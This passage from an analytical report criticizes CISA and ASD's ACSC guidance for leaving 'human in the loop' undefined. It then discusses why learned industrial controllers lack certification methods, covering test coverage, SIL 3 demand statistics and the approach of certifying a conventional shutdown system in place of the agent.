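The main recommendation in the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC depends on the phrase "human in the loop", which the guidance does not define. Its appendix defines only AI, OT, safety, security and risk. The phrase could mean that a person approves each command, that a person watches and can stop the agent, or that software calls a person when a limit is crossed. An operator could switch off Luo and colleagues' chiller agent, but nobody approved its setpoints, so it would meet the second and third meanings but not the first.

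The agencies' defenders can reply that one definition could not suit dams, traffic lights and office buildings. Approving each command would be excessive for a floor-heating valve and too slow to help with a vessel that bursts in 20 seconds. The guidance allows for such differences by suggesting ordinary change management for AI that only recommends and automatic triggers for AI that acts.

The reply is a reason to have several definitions, but it doesn't justify having none. EASA has shown that a regulator can define levels of authority and attach different expectations to each, and the AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do. Without something similar, two plants can both claim to follow the guidance even if the operator at one checks every setpoint and the operator at the other is at home with a phone. An owner can supply the missing definition by writing down who must act, what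 independent readings they have, how long they have to respond, and what the plant does if nobody answers.

### Missing methods for certifying learned control

Many learned controllers have no accepted certification method. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software practices do not consider the assurance needs of data-driven learning. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional aviation methods. One traditional measure is how much of a program's code the tests have run. A single input can exercise every neuron in a network, so a perfect score may reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs.

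CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that would help companies show that they comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

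Engineers would need about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a learned shutdown function fails in fewer than one in 1,000 demands, as SIL 3 requires. Retraining the function could force them to start again.

Certifying the protection instead of the agent is now a good option for engineers who want to use learning agents. TR 5469 recognizes that arrangement, and a conventional shutdown system can meet existing standards whatever controls the process. This is why agents such as the one at Yokkaichi have been able to run equipment even though there is no method for certifying them. The arrangement works only if a conventional system can detect the danger and stop the process in time. If only a learned model can recognize the danger, for instance in camera images, the model becomes part of the safety function and the lack of a certification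 method is a problem again.
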